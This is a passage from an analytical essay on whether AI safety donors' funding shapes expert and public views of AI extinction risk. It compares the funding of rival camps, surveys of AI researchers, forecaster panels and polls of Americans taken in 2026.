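Even the full $44.4 million in election spending is only 2.4 per cent of what AI safety donors expect to give in 2026, and campaign advertisements don't produce experts. The same comparison can't be made for opponents of regulation without a total for the funding of their think tanks and campaigns.

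### "Others do it too"

The defenders' reply is a good answer to anyone who treats funding as proof of fraud on only one side. Sacks complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" while investors like him were paying for groups that wanted less regulation. If Moskovitz's money is a reason to ignore Redwood Research, Andreessen's is a reason to ignore Build American AI. The Koch network was also paying policy scholars long before Open Philanthropy existed.

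Pointing out that rival camps are funded too is a much weaker reply to critics such as Gebru, whose complaint is partly about how much money each side gets. AI ethics has donors, but they have promised far less money, and nobody ran a super PAC for it in 2026. A camp with an eighteenth of the budget can reasonably say that the other side is drowning it out, even if it takes grants too.

The reply that rival camps are funded too also doesn't make AI safety experts more independent. A listener learns almost nothing from either set of funded experts, even though the two in a sense cancel out. In the earlier example, a warning from a hand-picked expert raised a listener's estimate of a serious danger only from 20 to about 22 per cent. Suppose an expert whom AI investors chose for being relaxed about the danger then offers reassurance. This expert would do so 80 per cent of the time if the danger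 were real and 95 per cent of the time if it weren't, so the estimate falls to about 19 per cent. After hearing both experts, the listener is roughly where they began, whereas a single warning from an independent expert would have raised the estimate to 43 per cent.

Having funders on rival sides does help bring out facts that people can check. Weiss-Blatt has an incentive to go through Coefficient Giving's grants, and Johnston has an incentive to look into Leading the Future. Each finds things that the other side would not have published. Courts rely on the same idea when they let each party pay its own expert witnesses. But unlike most congressional aides and newspaper readers, a judge knows who is paying whom and can appoint a neutral expert.

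On the available figures, AI safety is the most concentrated of the three camps. In *the flood*, Leicht describes the camp's policy wing in Washington as a handful of advocacy groups that mostly share one narrow view of tactics. He expects newly rich AI company employees who want to donate to find few real choices. Humanity AI appears more diverse, with ten members, but their shared fund gives applicants fewer separate places to apply. The concentration of the opponents' funding is unknown, although three gifts supplied $75 million of Leading the Future's money.

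AI safety's record on disclosure is worse than its published grant databases suggest. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that Leading the Future names all its donors, while Public First Action, on the safety side, uses a type of nonprofit that can keep them secret. The criticism is more believable because it was awkward for Transformer to make, given its main funder. Build American AI almost certainly has undisclosed donors too. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* explains that Innovation Council Action doesn't have to disclose how much it has raised until it files an annual report. Transformer could find no record that the group had spent anything directly on federal elections. However, Coefficient Giving publishes far more about its research grants than the Koch network or Andreessen Horowitz does.

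The camps differ most in their commercial interests. The investors behind Leading the Future own shares in companies that regulation would restrict, and they are paying for arguments against regulation. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, but they have also paid for campaigns that could lower its value. The foundations that fund AI ethics have the least to gain financially. These differences are a good reason to discount the three camps' experts by different amounts, though donors can distort a field out of conviction as well as greed.

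Anthropic's $40 million doesn't fit easily into this ranking. In *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, White treats the super PAC fight as a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic over whose preferred rules will win. In her view, Anthropic's political efforts often hurt its competitors more than they protect the public. That may be too cynical about a company that has also supported rules binding on itself, but her suspicion is reasonable when a company pays to elect the people who will regulate it. White funds her work through reader subscriptions, which keeps her independent of every donor in the table, but subscribers have preferences too, and hers presumably want stories about corrupt technology companies.

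## Do people outside the funded network judge the risk differently?

People outside the funded network do judge the risk differently, but mostly in how likely they think it is. In late 2023 the typical AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something nearly as bad, at 5 per cent. Leaders of the AI safety field typically say 25 per cent. Very few researchers name extinction as their greatest worry about AI, yet more than half give an outcome that bad at least a 5 per cent chance. Donors could not have bought the opinions of so many researchers, although they may have helped to spread the concern.

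### AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, emailed a survey invitation to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. It offered $50 each, and 2,778 people replied, 15 per cent of those with working addresses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results. AI Impacts has taken money from Open Philanthropy, and the paper's acknowledgements thank Alexander Berger and Jaan Tallinn. The survey's organisers therefore had ties to the funded network, but most respondents did not.

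Respondents to the main question estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16 per cent. Other respondents, chosen at random, got a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Many respondents were evidently guessing, and the exact percentages deserve little trust.

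Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AI researchers' professional society AAAI, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics also declined, the true figures are lower than those the survey reported.

Even if everyone who ignored the email thought the danger negligible, the survey still found many worried researchers. In a separate question, 38 per cent of about 2,700 respondents, or about 1,020 people, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, once machines can do every task better than people. Even if all of the roughly 600 technical researchers who worked full-time on AI safety in 2025 were among them, more than 400 worried people would have had other jobs. Some of them may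 have held a small grant from a safety donor, but it is unlikely that most did.

Grace and colleagues asked the same main question in 2022, before ChatGPT and the extinction statement, and the median was 5 per cent then too. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 per cent between the two surveys. The publicity of 2023 doesn't seem to have made researchers more worried, though donors had been funding the field for years by then.

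Employer made little difference, with a median of 5 per cent in both universities and companies. People who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9 per cent, against 5 per cent for those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may think about it more. One table in the paper shows a much larger gap, with 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot about the subject giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 per cent chance. That figure can't be right, because another table gives the same group's median for that outcome as 5 per cent.

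### What worries researchers most

Critics of AI safety prefer the results of a University College London survey that asked a different question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the responses of 4,260 people who had published AI papers, collected in the summer of 2024. British public research money funded the work. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation. 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

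The 3 per cent figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4 per cent), advanced AI (2 per cent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 per cent) and disempowerment (1 per cent). Adding these to existential risk gives up to 12 per cent, slightly more than malicious use, though this may count some answers twice. A critic could fairly reply that merging all the categories about how people use AI gives nearly 25 per cent. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story". She adds that the figure was about the same in universities and companies.

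These findings don't contradict AI Impacts' results, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The London survey also has a bigger problem with non-response. Its stated response rate of 7.6 per cent includes everyone who started the questionnaire, but only about 4 per cent of those invited were included in the analysis.

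O'Donovan and colleagues found a larger divide between researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can, was inevitable and those who disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second. AAAI's survey suggests that many researchers doubted in 2024–25 that AGI was close. A panel of 24 researchers ran the survey as part of a wider study (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). Of the 475 people who answered, 67 per cent worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). About three-quarters thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That is a reason to expect less danger soon, but it isn't an estimate of how dangerous AGI would be.

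### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to comparing people inside and outside the funded network. The ERA Fellowship, a Cambridge training programme for AI safety researchers, paid for the work, and most of the safety researchers surveyed had been ERA fellows. The other respondents were mainly academics and company engineers.

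Safety researchers, academics and industry staff differed sharply on whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.6, 3.3 and 3.6 respectively. They differed less on whether technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, averaging 4.7, 4.0 and 3.7. Many people outside the network seem to think the danger is real but exaggerated. However, only 111 people took part, and the published averages imply that just seven or eight were safety researchers.

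Severin Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the arguments. In his survey, 63 per cent of respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. It is also unclear which caused which, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

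In his survey, Field randomly assigned people to read a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news story about AI. The warnings had no clear effect on readers' views. Having people read a few pages is a weak test of whether a whole literature would persuade them, but the result does not support the idea that hearing the argument would be enough to change sceptics' minds.

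### Forecasters and safety leaders in 2026

Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), says the panel aims to map the full range of views. Not all the experts are AI researchers. The panel's *Wave 2* (2025) describes an earlier round in which 63 of the 277 experts were computer scientists and 97 worked at policy think tanks, some of which may depend on safety donors.

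In May and June 2026, before that summer's break-ins, the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median as 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if AI can match or beat the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. Some of the disagreement between worried and relaxed experts may therefore be about how fast AI will improve, which should become clear fairly soon.

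The panel also considered a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts put the chance at 62 per cent and superforecasters at 70 per cent. Superforecasters earn their title through accurate forecasts, so their answer is good evidence that concern about serious harm doesn't depend on belonging to the AI safety community. It provides little evidence about extinction, a far more extreme event.

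Leaders of the AI safety community gave much higher figures for extinction or permanent disempowerment. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people who attended an invitation-only summit run by the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2026. Their median was 25 per cent by 2100. The lowest answer was 5 per cent, the same as the typical AI researcher's answer in 2023. One commenter complained that the organisers had chosen guests "for belief alignment" and were amplifying existing voices. The write-up says the sample probably leans towards worried people.

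| Survey | Who ran or paid for it | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 AI researchers | Median 5% for extinction or disempowerment |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | British public research funders | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 3% worry most about existential risk |
| AAAI, 2024–25 | A professional society | 475 researchers and students | About 76% doubt that scaling leads to AGI |
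| Field, published 2025 | ERA Fellowship | 111 AI experts | 77% say researchers should be concerned about catastrophe |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 2026 | Centre for Effective Altruism | 59 summit guests | Median 25% for extinction or disempowerment |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Itself, with donor support | Experts in AI, economics and policy | Median 2% or 10% for mass death, depending on AI progress |

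### The missing comparison

None of these surveys sorts its respondents by whether a safety donor has funded them. Researchers could make that comparison fairly cheaply. They would check a large list of people who publish on AI against the public grant records of Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, ask everyone the same questions, and compare funded authors with unfunded ones of similar age, speciality and citation record.

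A survey of about 170 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting a 15-point difference in the share who put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more. At AI Impacts' response rate, getting 170 responses from funded researchers would mean inviting more than 1,100 of them. That is nearly twice the field's entire technical workforce in 2025, so the survey would need a much higher response rate or a broader definition of "funded".

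Repeating the survey every year would make it much more useful. If people's risk estimates were already high before their first grant, that would point to selection. If their estimates rose afterwards while those of similar unfunded people didn't, the grant or the new colleagues who came with it probably had an effect. It would also help to record money from AI companies, because many people outside the safety donors' network depend on those companies, which have their own stake in the issue.

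### Governments, sceptics and lab staff

The best-known government-backed assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which about 30 countries support. Its first full edition, in January 2025, described experts as divided over whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) note in *Studying People to Study AI* that the report also called for better evidence on present problems such as deepfakes and manipulation. So a publicly funded assessment took catastrophic risk seriously without endorsing the most alarming view. But it isn't fully independent of the dispute, because its chair, Yoshua Bengio, had taken an Open Philanthropy grant years earlier.

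The Trump administration, which has no sympathy for safety donors, has also treated some advanced models as dangerous. On 12 June 2026 it suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But its use of export controls suggests that it was worried about what foreigners might do with the models rather than about the models escaping control.

Some of the most eminent sceptics don't need the safety donors' approval. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio for work on the same technology. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate of an AI catastrophe as below 0.01 per cent, Hinton's as 10 to 20 per cent and Bengio's as 20 per cent. The other two estimates are at least a thousand times LeCun's, though all three men were famous before they joined the argument. Money is a poor explanation for either LeCun's view or Hinton's,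 because both had a financial interest in the technology, LeCun through more than a decade at Meta and Hinton through his work at Google.

The same list partly supports critics who say the funded network is unusually alarmed. Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky, Dan Hendrycks and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who all built their reputations largely inside it, put the chance of catastrophe between 46 and more than 95 per cent. Vitalik Buterin, a major donor, puts it at only 10 per cent. The figures come from interviews and posts that define catastrophe differently, so small differences between them mean nothing.

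Warnings from the heads of AI companies are weaker evidence, because a critic can dismiss them as advertising. Sam Altman, for example, has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Junior employees, such as the roughly 1,300 who asked the government to slow automated AI development, have less to gain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety are at risk of being "too cozy with AI companies".

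But lab employees are not a random sample of engineers. Forlini reports that many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they already feared what AI could do. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which Tallinn's fund supports. Company researchers as a whole are no more alarmed than academics, and O'Donovan and colleagues found them more likely to say that the public worries too much. Lab staff who speak out show that their concern is sincere, but their views don't represent those of their profession.

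The Philadelphia Inquirer goes further and says that most experts see no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger to the entire species". That may be true of imminent danger, but most experts do not seem to dismiss the danger altogether, since 58 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

### Agreement that began inside the network

People who take no money from donors can still get their opinions from work that donors paid for. In March 2026 a Harvard audience heard a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50 per cent before the event and, among the 89 people who answered both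 times, 70 per cent afterwards.

The audience's agreement is much weaker evidence for the warning than 89 independent judgements would be. Hardly any of the audience can have been paid by a donor, but they chose to come to a talk about the book, and their estimates rose after they heard its argument. AI researchers have also had years to absorb Nick Bostrom's and Stuart Russell's arguments, and Karanam thinks the language of existential risk has spread from a Silicon Valley niche into the mainstream.

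A researcher who looks for a flaw in Russell's argument and finds none adds some evidence about the risk, while one who repeats a colleague's percentage adds almost no evidence. Both give the same answer in a survey, so surveys are better at showing how far concern has spread than how many people reached it through their own reasoning. The same problem affects sceptics, many of whom got their views on AI risk from colleagues in company labs.

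### Did donors manufacture public distrust?

David Sacks blamed donor-funded propaganda for Americans' distrust of AI. In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63 per cent of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) notes that the poll followed warnings from industry figures. The poll also appeared about a week after Jacob Coxon resigned. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

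But extinction doesn't seem to be the main reason people distrust AI. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to human relationships. The finding is more believable because it was awkward for a safety group to publish. People in the Quinnipiac poll were also much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others than about AI threatening humanity.

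In an October AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Someone could think that because of jobs, schools or electricity bills, without considering extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it, and that they are hopeful about its scientific uses but worried about jobs.

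British figures suggest another source of distrust. In a 2023 government survey, 36 per cent of the public did not think AI would have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with under 1 per cent of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed the following year. Yet both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed mainly about AI's benefits, and donors who warn about extinction have little reason to tell people that AI is useless. In the forecasting panel, the American public put the chance of the smaller AI disaster at 35 per cent, lower than the experts' estimate.

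The trend is also more complicated than Sacks's account. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about that risk in 2023. By 2026, concern had risen to 61 per cent among liberals and slipped to 44 per cent among conservatives. A donor campaign could produce that pattern if it reached mostly liberals, but it seems at least as likely that opposition to a president who champions AI contributed.

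Safety donors spent most of the past decade trying to persuade elite institutions rather than the public. To support his claim, Sacks would need to show that people who saw donor-funded material came to distrust AI more than similar people who didn't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that such material can change the views of a receptive audience. But the episode of Hank Green's show that ControlAI sponsored drew only 1.8 million views, about 1 per cent as many as Coxon's thread.
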